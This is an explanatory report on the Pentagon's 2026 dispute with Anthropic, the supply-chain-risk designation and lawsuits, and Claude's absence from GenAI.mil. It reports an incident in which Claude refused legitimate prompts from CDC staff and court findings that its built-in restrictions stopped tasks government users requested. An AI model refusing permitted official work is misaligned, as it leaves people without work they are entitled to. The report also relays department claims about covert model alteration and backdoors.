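# Why Anthropic's Claude was left out of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil expansion in September 2026

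## What the Pentagon announced and which model was missing

GenAI.mil is the website where staff of the US Department of War use commercial artificial intelligence (AI) models for unclassified work. "Department of War" is the name President Donald Trump gave the Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon, by executive order in September 2025. The site opened in December 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini. On Monday 31 August 2026, the department announced that it had added ChatGPT Mil, a military version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. In a second release that day, it announced Grok for Government, supplied by Starshield AI. The launch has been dated to September because much of the news coverage came out on 1 September.

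Claude was not on the list. Its maker, the American company Anthropic, is a leading AI developer, and Claude competes directly with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. As recently as February 2026, Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, where it ran through a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

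### What staff can do on GenAI.mil

The site is open to nearly all of the department's military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, more than 3 million people in all. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026) describes an abrupt launch on 9 December, when a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers and people in at least one Army office wondered whether they had been hacked. A memo from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth resolved the confusion, and he told staff to "log in, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately."

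The security grade of GenAI.mil determines what users may type into it. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level", and the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) states that every tool on the site is certified for Impact Level 5 (IL5), the highest grade for unclassified data. IL5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive and not public but also not secret. Classified material must be kept on separate networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, for which the Pentagon announced a separate AI programme in May 2026.

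A supplier cannot reach IL5 with its ordinary product. A defence official told Nextgov/FCW that controlled information cannot go on a commercial model, so engineers have to build a version in a separate environment (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). A former official who had taken part in such work called it "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's computing, builds the environment. This involves finding the computing power, keeping track of users and their security conditions, compiling the data the model will draw on and anticipating what people will ask of it. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

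IL5 approval covers the environment and the information in it, and eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026) points out that it does not establish which model is more accurate or better suited to a task. The approval also doesn't specify what the models will be used for. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that the department listed "planning" among ChatGPT Mil's uses without specifying whether that included military planning. When NOTUS asked about this and about intelligence analysis, targeting and weapons work, a Pentagon official replied that the tools had IL5 certification, without addressing those activities. Unnamed officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov/FCW on background that they did not want to use the site's models for combat, but nobody has published a rule to that effect.

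The department's descriptions of the three models overlap a good deal:

- **Gemini for Government** holds conversations, looks up documents before it answers (a technique called retrieval-augmented generation) and grounds its answers in Google Search. The department claimed at launch that this "dramatically reduces" hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, but gave no figures.
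- **ChatGPT Mil** centres on chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot that users set up for a particular job. The department recommends it for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that staff could use it for things like travel forms, and that it launched on a model named GPT-5.4 Terra, with GPT-5.6 Terra to follow soon.
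- **Grok for Government** has three reasoning modes (Auto, Fast and Expert), persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" for storing an office's know-how. The department's examples are market research for people who buy things and supply-chain management for people who move them.

The defence official who spoke to Nextgov/FCW described a simpler split, with Gemini for searching and scraping sources and ChatGPT for text. The official said the department wanted to offer all these models so that people could pick the one they preferred for a task.

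The department's release did not explain the name Starshield AI. Elon Musk announced in early February 2026 that xAI, his AI company and the developer of Grok, would merge with the rocket company SpaceX. By mid-February, Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) described xAI as SpaceX's wholly owned subsidiary. SpaceX's *Starshield* is a secured satellite network for government customers, so Starshield AI appears to be the government-facing label for Musk's merged AI business, which some reporters call SpaceXAI. DefenseScoop describes Grok for Government as an xAI model tailored for federal use, so Starshield AI is not a fourth developer with its own model.

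### Nine months from one model to three

The department intended from the start to have several models on the site. At the launch, Emil Michael, the under secretary who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, confirmed that products from companies other than Google would follow. DefenseScoop's launch-day report, *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025), noted that the department's Chief Digital and AI Office already had contracts with Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google, each worth up to $200 million.

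DefenseScoop wrote in August 2026 that officials had said in December that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok "would soon follow". The official launch release promises only more "world-class AI models", and the launch-day report attributes nothing more specific to Michael. But Lane's Air Force article, *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*, supports the claim. Maj. Gage Egierski, who leads the Air Force department's AI programme, told Lane that the platform would provide models from "leading AI companies like Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI." So at least one responsible officer expected Claude on the site, though he gave no date.

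Both Grok and ChatGPT launched later than predicted. The department signed an agreement with xAI on 22 December 2025, which the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* described as "paving the way" for Grok. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said in a January speech that Grok "will go live later this month", but it did not launch that month. The agreement with OpenAI followed on 9 February 2026, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and work began that month on a version of ChatGPT suitable for controlled information. In June, an OpenAI official expected it to debut in "early July", as Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*, but it launched about eight weeks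 later than that. From agreement to launch, Grok took a little over eight months and ChatGPT nearly seven.

Some reporters mistook the agreements for launches. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* described GenAI.mil as "later adding" xAI's suite before ChatGPT. Axios wrote on 19 February that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were all available in the military's unclassified systems. That may have been true of other unclassified systems, but not of GenAI.mil. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) added to the confusion by describing the company as "joining the other frontier AI labs" on the platform, when only Google had a working product there. On the morning of 31 August, Nextgov/FCW still reported that nobody had announced a formal deployment of xAI's tool. Both *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, by the department's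 reporter Lopez, and Federal News Network's *Defense Dept opens use of three major AI tools for employees* (2026) date the launch of the two new models to that Monday.

With the correction, Claude was one of three models that officials expected on the site in February but that had not yet arrived. It did not become the only one missing until 31 August. The mistaken version made Anthropic the lone holdout already in February, while its three rivals served the department's staff.

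Use of the site grew quickly at first and then more slowly. It passed one million users by 9 February, two months after opening. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported 1.5 million in June, and on 31 August the department gave a figure of 1.7 million, a little over half of its personnel. These figures count "unique users", which include anyone who has signed on, so they do not show how many people use the site in a given week or for how much of their work.

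### How the press explained the gap

The department gave no reason for leaving Claude out. Neither of the two releases of 31 August mentions Claude or Anthropic, and neither does Lopez's article for Pentagon News. When DefenseScoop asked the department about the announcements, an official said it would keep building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier that makes it hard to switch to another. Officials used the same idea in the Grok release. Avoiding vendor lock is a decent reason to have more than one model on the site, but it cannot explain Claude's absence, since a fourth supplier would reduce the dependence further. Gizmodo's *US Military Rolls Out Custom Versions of ChatGPT and Grok for 'Warfighters'* called vendor lock "an interesting concern" given the feud with Anthropic.

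The explanations therefore came from reporters, and they differed. DefenseScoop gave the most direct one, reporting that a dispute with Anthropic "derailed plans to add Claude to the platform", but it did not attribute that claim to any official, named or unnamed. In its account, the dispute was about contract terms. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to use whatever it bought for any lawful purpose.

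Other outlets reported Claude's absence alongside Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon without saying that one caused the other. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez called Claude "notably absent" and then recounted a "falling out": Hegseth's public criticism in January of AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", Trump's order in February that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth's move to label the company a "supply-chain risk", a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems. Gizmodo called Claude "the only major AI model missing" and described the failed negotiations, the label and the two lawsuits that Anthropic filed in response. eWeek was the most careful, saying under the heading "The Anthropic factor" that the launch took place "against the backdrop" of a worsening relationship. It also reported that Michael had said before the launch that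 the department expected to finish removing Anthropic's products by the end of September, which means the Pentagon was already taking Claude out of its systems when it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil.

The Pentagon had also left Anthropic out before August. In May, it signed agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. DW reported that the deals "notably left out Anthropic" and gave the dispute over safety restrictions as the reason.

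Oddly, the uses that Anthropic refused to permit have little to do with the site's everyday work, such as travel forms and market research. OpenAI, whose models were included, also sets limits. According to NOTUS, its separate agreement with the Pentagon allows lawful uses but restricts domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and some high-stakes decisions, though the department did not say whether those restrictions apply to ChatGPT Mil. If the Pentagon had refused to accept any limits, it seems OpenAI would have been left out too, unless the two companies' limits differ in a way that mattered to the Pentagon.

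The coverage doesn't distinguish between two possible reasons for Claude's absence. Anthropic and the department may never have agreed on terms, in which case Claude would have been missing even without a ban. Or the government's ban may have kept Claude out when it might otherwise have joined the other models. The difference matters because a court can strike down a ban without requiring the department to buy anything. Claude was missing from the launch even though a federal judge in California had ruled against the government only days earlier. A second case was still pending in Washington. Which of the two reasons explains Claude's absence on 31 August, and does the court record support the reasons each side gave for the underlying dispute?

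## How talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil ended in a ban

The dispute that ended in a ban on Claude began in talks about deploying it on GenAI.mil. According to the court record, those talks started in autumn 2025, when the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude's use. News reports tend to start the story in 2026. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), for example, says the dispute began "earlier this year" with a clash over military uses of Claude.

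That chronology comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, four days before ChatGPT Mil and Grok launched. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, allowed only when the parties have no real dispute about the facts that matter, so the order has a long section of undisputed facts. Its accounts of several private conversations are undisputed because an Anthropic executive gave sworn testimony and the department offered no evidence against it, not because both sides gave the same account.

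### Claude's standing before the talks

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude through Palantir since November 2024, according to the same court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers and supplied through partner companies. Claude Gov can analyse documents marked Top Secret, whereas the ordinary Claude may refuse to work with classified material.

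After an 18-month review, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, authorised Claude for work at Impact Levels 4 and 5 and at FedRAMP High, the top grade in the federal programme for approving cloud services. GenAI.mil requires Impact Level 5, so Claude met that requirement about six months before the site opened. Engineers would still have had to connect Claude to the site. The court found that the department had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

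The department signed an agreement with Anthropic that July, and in August GSA arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

Anthropic's usage policy for the department always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its Washington case, states that to the company's knowledge the department did not object to the two restrictions when it started using Claude Gov.

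The department's position seems to have changed because a new official took charge. Emil Michael took over its AI portfolio in August 2025 and read the contracts he had inherited. "There's 25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do," he told the news site Pirate Wires. He objected to a ban on using Claude to plan kinetic strikes, meaning physical attacks such as bombing, among other terms. Anthropic says the department made its new demand in September 2025.

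### Trading drafts

The department wanted to be free to put every version of Claude to "all lawful uses", and it wanted the same freedom for its contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions, including the ban on planning strikes. It kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare because it did not consider Claude safe for either. The parties still disagreed about those two uses and about whether a supplier could set any limit at all.

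Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft contract language by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The two sides also met on 4 December, and what Anthropic said there is one of the few seriously disputed parts of the chronology. Michael later declared in court that Anthropic's leaders told him the department would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Michael asked Amodei in December about hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States, and that the answer outraged him. This was probably the same conversation. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) calls the two sides' accounts of such an exchange "starkly different".

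GenAI.mil opened on 9 December, five days after the meeting, offering only Gemini. The talks then stalled for weeks, partly because Amodei fell ill, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. When Michael wrote again on 14 January, his position had hardened because Hegseth had ordered officials five days earlier to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. That order left him little room to accept even two exceptions.

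Amodei replied on 15 January with a detailed explanation of his proposed limits. He wrote that they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the limits "just not workable" and offering "one more chance to align on core principles". Michael also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

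Meanwhile, both sides were arguing in public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. On 15 February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the department was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic and was pressing four AI companies, including Anthropic, for the same "all lawful purposes" terms. Late that evening, Amodei wrote to Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language, according to the email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

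Another grievance surfaced that month, when Gioino (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had reportedly raised concerns about the use of Claude in the January raid on Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, told Gioino that the department was reviewing its relationship with the company. The August court order appears to describe the same episode, though it doesn't name the operation. According to the order, an Anthropic executive commented on the operation to a software vendor, and the department took this as questioning the use of Claude. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

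Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, testified that the private talks "remained cordial and amicable" up to 27 February, and Michael did not contradict her in his declarations.

### The meeting of 24 February

Amodei and Heck met Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. The court relied on Heck's account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous warfare "understandable". But he said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not describe Claude as unsafe, insecure or compromised.

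He then set a deadline. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". (Parnell gave the time publicly as 5:01.) If it refused, Hegseth said, the department might do one of two things:

- **Designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.** The department would do this immediately and would stop the company from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it or any other federal agency.
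- **Invoke the Defense Production Act.** This is a law from 1950 that gives the president powers over private industry for the sake of national defence. Under Hegseth's proposal, the department would declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the two restrictions.

These threats were inconsistent, because a designation would imply that Claude was too dangerous for military systems, and compulsion that the military couldn't do without it. Some evidence suggests that officials believed they needed Claude. "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them," an official told Axios around the time of the meeting. The government never carried out the Defense Production Act threat.

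### The last days before the ban

The department sent new contract language that week, and Anthropic rejected it in a public statement on Thursday 26 February. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to its request. Anthropic described the new draft as a supposed compromise with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (quoted in OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards as dispute nears deadline*, 2026). Michael responded on X by accusing Amodei of having a "God-complex" and wanting personal control of the US military.

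The final obstacle was apparently surveillance rather than weapons. *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* reports that on Friday afternoon Anthropic learned that the department still wanted to use Claude to analyse data collected in bulk from Americans. That could include search histories, location records and credit-card transactions, all cross-referenced. Anthropic refused, and the deal collapsed. This account comes from Anthropic's side, but it fits Amodei's emails. He had pointed out in them that US law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to obey the law would not protect the limit he cared about.

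At 3:47 p.m., 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that he was ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he told military contractors to stop dealing with it. He called the decision final. Neither man cited a law authorizing these actions.

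The negotiations continued while the department formalized the designation. Michael completed the memorandum setting out its reasons for the designation on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language, writing "I think we are very close here" and adding that he was running out of time. Anthropic received Hegseth's letters later that day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported on 5 March that Amodei and the Pentagon were talking again, but they reached no agreement that put Claude on GenAI.mil.

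### What each measure covered

By the end of that week the government had taken five steps against Anthropic. They rest on different authority and apply to different people, though together they are often called "the ban" or "the blacklist".

- **Trump's directive of 27 February** applied to every federal agency, including those with no connection to defence. It told them to cease all use of Anthropic's technology immediately and declared that the government would never do business with the company again. Agencies already using its products, such as the Department of War, had six months to phase them out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. As an example of the directive's reach, the California court mentioned the National Endowment for the Arts using Claude to design its website.
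- **Hegseth's directive of 27 February** reached private companies. No contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military. On its wording, a company that ran its customer-service chatbot on Claude could not also be a defence contractor. Hegseth nonetheless required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.
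- **The Section 3252 designation**, dated 3 March, is much narrower. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) is a defence procurement law aimed at sabotage of sensitive systems. The designation excluded Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor, from the department's purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. It did not extend to other agencies or to a contractor's unrelated business.
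- **The Section 4713 designation**, also dated 3 March, came in a separate letter under a 2018 law on supply-chain security (41 U.S.C. § 4713). Hegseth applied it to all Anthropic products and services that meet the law's definitions and invoked every procurement measure that the law offers. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April, from the federal appeals court in Washington, describes the result: the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on the department's work. Contractors could still use Claude for other customers.
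- **The removal order** was an internal memorandum from the department's Chief Information Officer. The California court dates it to 5 March, while other sources give 6 March. It told every part of the department to take Anthropic's products out of "all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, and to strike them from the lists and marketplaces through which officials buy technology. It also applied to all contracts with defence companies, current and future.

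The removal order bears most directly on GenAI.mil. The site handles unclassified work, so it is not obviously a national security system under Section 3252, but it is plainly one of the department's systems. Counted from 5 March, the 180 days ran out on 1 September, the day after the department added ChatGPT and Grok.

Civilian agencies began complying with Trump's directive within hours. On 27 February GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude.

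### Two lawsuits in two courts

Anthropic sued on Monday 9 March, five days after it received the letters. It had to file in two courts because challenges to an exclusion under the 2018 law must go to the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the Section 4713 designation there. It challenged both February directives and the Section 3252 designation in the federal district court in northern California.

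In California, the company sought a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a measure while the case goes on. In Washington, it asked the judges to pause the Section 4713 designation or, failing that, to hear the case sooner. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* dates that motion to 11 March.

At this point Anthropic still had not seen the department's reasons in full. Hegseth had stated his conclusion in his Section 4713 letter without giving any supporting facts, and the department did not hand over Michael's memorandum until 19 March, hours before its response in the Washington case was due. Anthropic did not ask either court to make the department buy Claude, because it accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers.

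## The Pentagon's case: no supplier may limit lawful military use

The department's case rests on accountability. Voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary of war, and both answer for what the armed forces do. Congress and the courts already limit how the military may use force and gather information, so in the department's view a software company, whose head nobody elects, takes a decision away from the people responsible for it when it adds its own limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military in a post on 27 February, which is reproduced in full in the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

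Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same argument more calmly in April, after the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the Section 4713 designation. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, he wrote that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company", and that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if its sensitive systems contain them. By his argument, a company may stay out of military work, but once it takes part, it can't choose among lawful uses. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act went further, because invoking it would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the department's terms.

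Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, but he and the department disagreed over whether a limit in a sales contract is such a decision. The department thinks it is, because the limit stops a commander from doing something the law allows. This reasoning implies that if the law fails to cover some new danger from AI, Congress should change the law rather than leave a company to add the missing rule to its terms of service.

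### The strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026

Anthropic had faced the demand for "all lawful uses" since the autumn. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), made it a rule for every supplier. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, describes the memorandum as one of three issued that day that together set out an "AI-first" agenda.

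Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. He wanted the military to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A department that replaces its models this often depends heavily on how the supplier trains the next one, and this dependence became important in the case against Anthropic.

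Hegseth also launched seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, GenAI.mil, aims to give all staff access to leading models "at all classification levels". Another, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.) The same strategy therefore covers office work and targeting, which may be why the department insisted on the same clause for GenAI.mil, a website people use for tasks such as writing travel forms.

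The clause appears near the end, in a section partly headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to any department contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) reported that this job went to the under secretary for research and engineering, Michael's post, but the memorandum assigns it to the acquisition office. That office later joined the Chief Information Officer in recommending that Hegseth designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

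Hegseth made no exceptions to the clause in the memorandum. He also didn't define "lawful" or name anyone to settle disagreements about whether a use is lawful, so presumably the department's own lawyers decide first.

### The problem of asking permission

Officials also told Axios that the military could not work with a supplier if it had to argue over individual uses before or after the fact.

Someone would have to decide how the two restrictions apply to particular cases. It might not be clear, for example, whether a system that picks out incoming drones counts as autonomous warfare if an officer has three seconds to cancel each shot, or how many Americans' records an analyst can search before the search becomes mass surveillance. If the contract doesn't settle such questions, a cautious officer has to give up the use or ask the company. The department's main example is the real-time call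 for an exception that Michael says Anthropic asked for in December, which would be hardest to fit in during a missile attack.

This is a good argument against case-by-case permission, but it is less clear that Anthropic wanted such control. The company denies ever seeking a role in approving operations, and Amodei told the department he knew of no operation that Anthropic's restrictions had obstructed.

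The D.C. Circuit wrote, however, that Claude's built-in restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. In the California case, the department's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's built-in limits can block legitimate official work, but not that Claude Gov did so in a military setting.

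### How the Michael memo describes a growing threat

Hegseth had already announced the designation when Michael finished his four-page memo. Michael had to explain in the memo why a disagreement over contract terms endangered national security.

Part of his explanation is technical. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. In the California case, the department later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models already in military systems.

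Biases and drift could affect any supplier's model, so Michael cited Anthropic's conduct as the reason to single it out. In his account, the risk grew from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an "unacceptable national security threat" during the talks.

He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". Nobody disputes that Anthropic insisted on such terms, but the department had used Claude Gov under the same two restrictions since March 2025, so only the department's policy had changed.

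According to Michael, the risk rose again when Anthropic claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He gave no details in the memo, but in a court declaration on 24 March he explained that he meant the proposed phone calls for exceptions. He objected to the company having a say during an emergency, which the calls would have given it. His description is unusual, because allowing exceptions makes a restriction looser than a flat ban.

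Michael also wrote that in the final weeks Anthropic had used the talks for its "own public relations" and had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is the memo's weakest evidence of a security risk, because a company that plans to tamper with military software has little reason to advertise its objections, and Pentagon officials were also briefing reporters about the dispute. The department's lawyers later told the California court that the department would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without any public statement. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's account, in which the public statements helped to raise the risk.

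Finally, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude "during a time of active military operations", even though the existing contract clearly permitted that use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as writing that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. This point is more serious than the press statements because if a supplier questions a use that its own terms allow, the military can't be sure of the product even after both sides have signed.

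The evidence for the charge is thin, though. Michael traced it to the one comment to a software vendor, and the administrative record does not show whether the executive who made the comment doubted that Claude could do the task or that the task was legal or right. Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual prohibitions barred the use, but Michael wrote that the contract plainly allowed it.

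These four complaints are reasons not to trust Anthropic, and the two courts disagreed about whether such reasons were enough. None of the complaints concerns a fault found in Claude or a link to a foreign power.

### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had never raised such concerns helps the department's case, because the clause is harder to call unreasonable if other leading AI companies can accept it. The terms they accepted are only partly public.

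OpenAI has been the most open about its terms. When it announced in February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, it accepted the department's phrase "all lawful uses" and said the models there would have safeguards "at the model and platform level". It did not explain what the safeguards block or what happens if one stops a lawful request. The announcement covered only unclassified work, and a spokesperson told Axios that classified work would need a new or modified agreement. The separate agreement that NOTUS later described includes limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

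xAI seems to have accepted the clause most fully. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the company had agreed to "all lawful use" at any classification level, although xAI did not respond to requests for comment. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* adds that officials considered Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude, and admitted that replacing Claude with it would be difficult.

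Google declined to comment to Axios on its terms. Axios reported that all three companies had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. This is consistent with OpenAI's announcement only if "ordinary" refers to the safeguards in commercial products and OpenAI replaced them with others. In February, a senior official was confident that Google and OpenAI would also accept the clause for classified work, but people familiar with the companies' thinking told Axios that this was not clear-cut.

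The department can fairly claim that other suppliers met its terms for GenAI.mil, but those terms were fairly easy to meet. One source told Axios that the clause was hardly relevant to unclassified work, because people would be making PowerPoint slides rather than autonomous weapons.

OpenAI's example also suggests that the department tolerates some safeguards. It seems to object to contracts that let the supplier forbid a lawful use. But a safeguard inside a model can also stop a lawful use, and with less warning than a written term. Michael made this point against Anthropic after the designation, arguing that policy preferences built into Claude could leave the military with ineffective equipment, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt's Decision to Label Anthropic as 'Supply Chain Risk'*. The same worry would apply to OpenAI's model-level safeguards, unless the department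 trusts OpenAI more for signing the clause.

### Why the department did more than buy elsewhere

The department can buy from companies that offer better terms without declaring Anthropic a danger. Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, made this objection before the D.C. Circuit on 19 May. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports his argument that if Claude doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it. The Society for the Rule of Law, a conservative legal group, publicised a brief that makes much the same point, that Anthropic may configure its products as it likes for lawful uses and the department may turn them down.

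The department had ordinary ways to do this. It can end a contract when that is in the government's interest, and it can negotiate with a main contractor to drop a subcontractor. The Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog remarked that the department had instead invoked a rarely used security law.

The department responds that ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from its supply chain. Palantir and other contractors had built Claude into products and services they supplied to the government, and the department would have had to find and examine these one by one. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth wanted a "clean break" to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of investigating every contractor's possible uses of Claude.

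The department's lawyers also told the California court that better contract terms would not have solved the problem, because Anthropic could still "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" Claude to reflect its own "moral and policy judgments". Lawfare, a legal news site, describes the concern as being about undisclosed guardrails that could endanger troops and civilians. On that reasoning, Anthropic would have remained a risk even after accepting the clause, but Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February implied that acceptance would be enough.

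The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, compared with 15 supporting Anthropic, most of them joint briefs. AFPI argues that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, granted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but wrote that it can't expect "the benefits of becoming embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto". In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026), the institute's chief legal affairs officer added that a company that markets itself as indispensable to the country's future cannot then decide when the country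 may use its technology to defend itself.

AFPI's argument is probably the best form of the department's case, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives or on a disputed remark about an operation. Even a critical analysis in Lawfare grants that Claude raises real questions about supplier reliability, though it concludes that the designation went beyond the law. The difficulty is that AFPI's argument would make any supplier that attaches conditions to an important product a supply-chain risk, and that could include OpenAI if its reported limits are binding.

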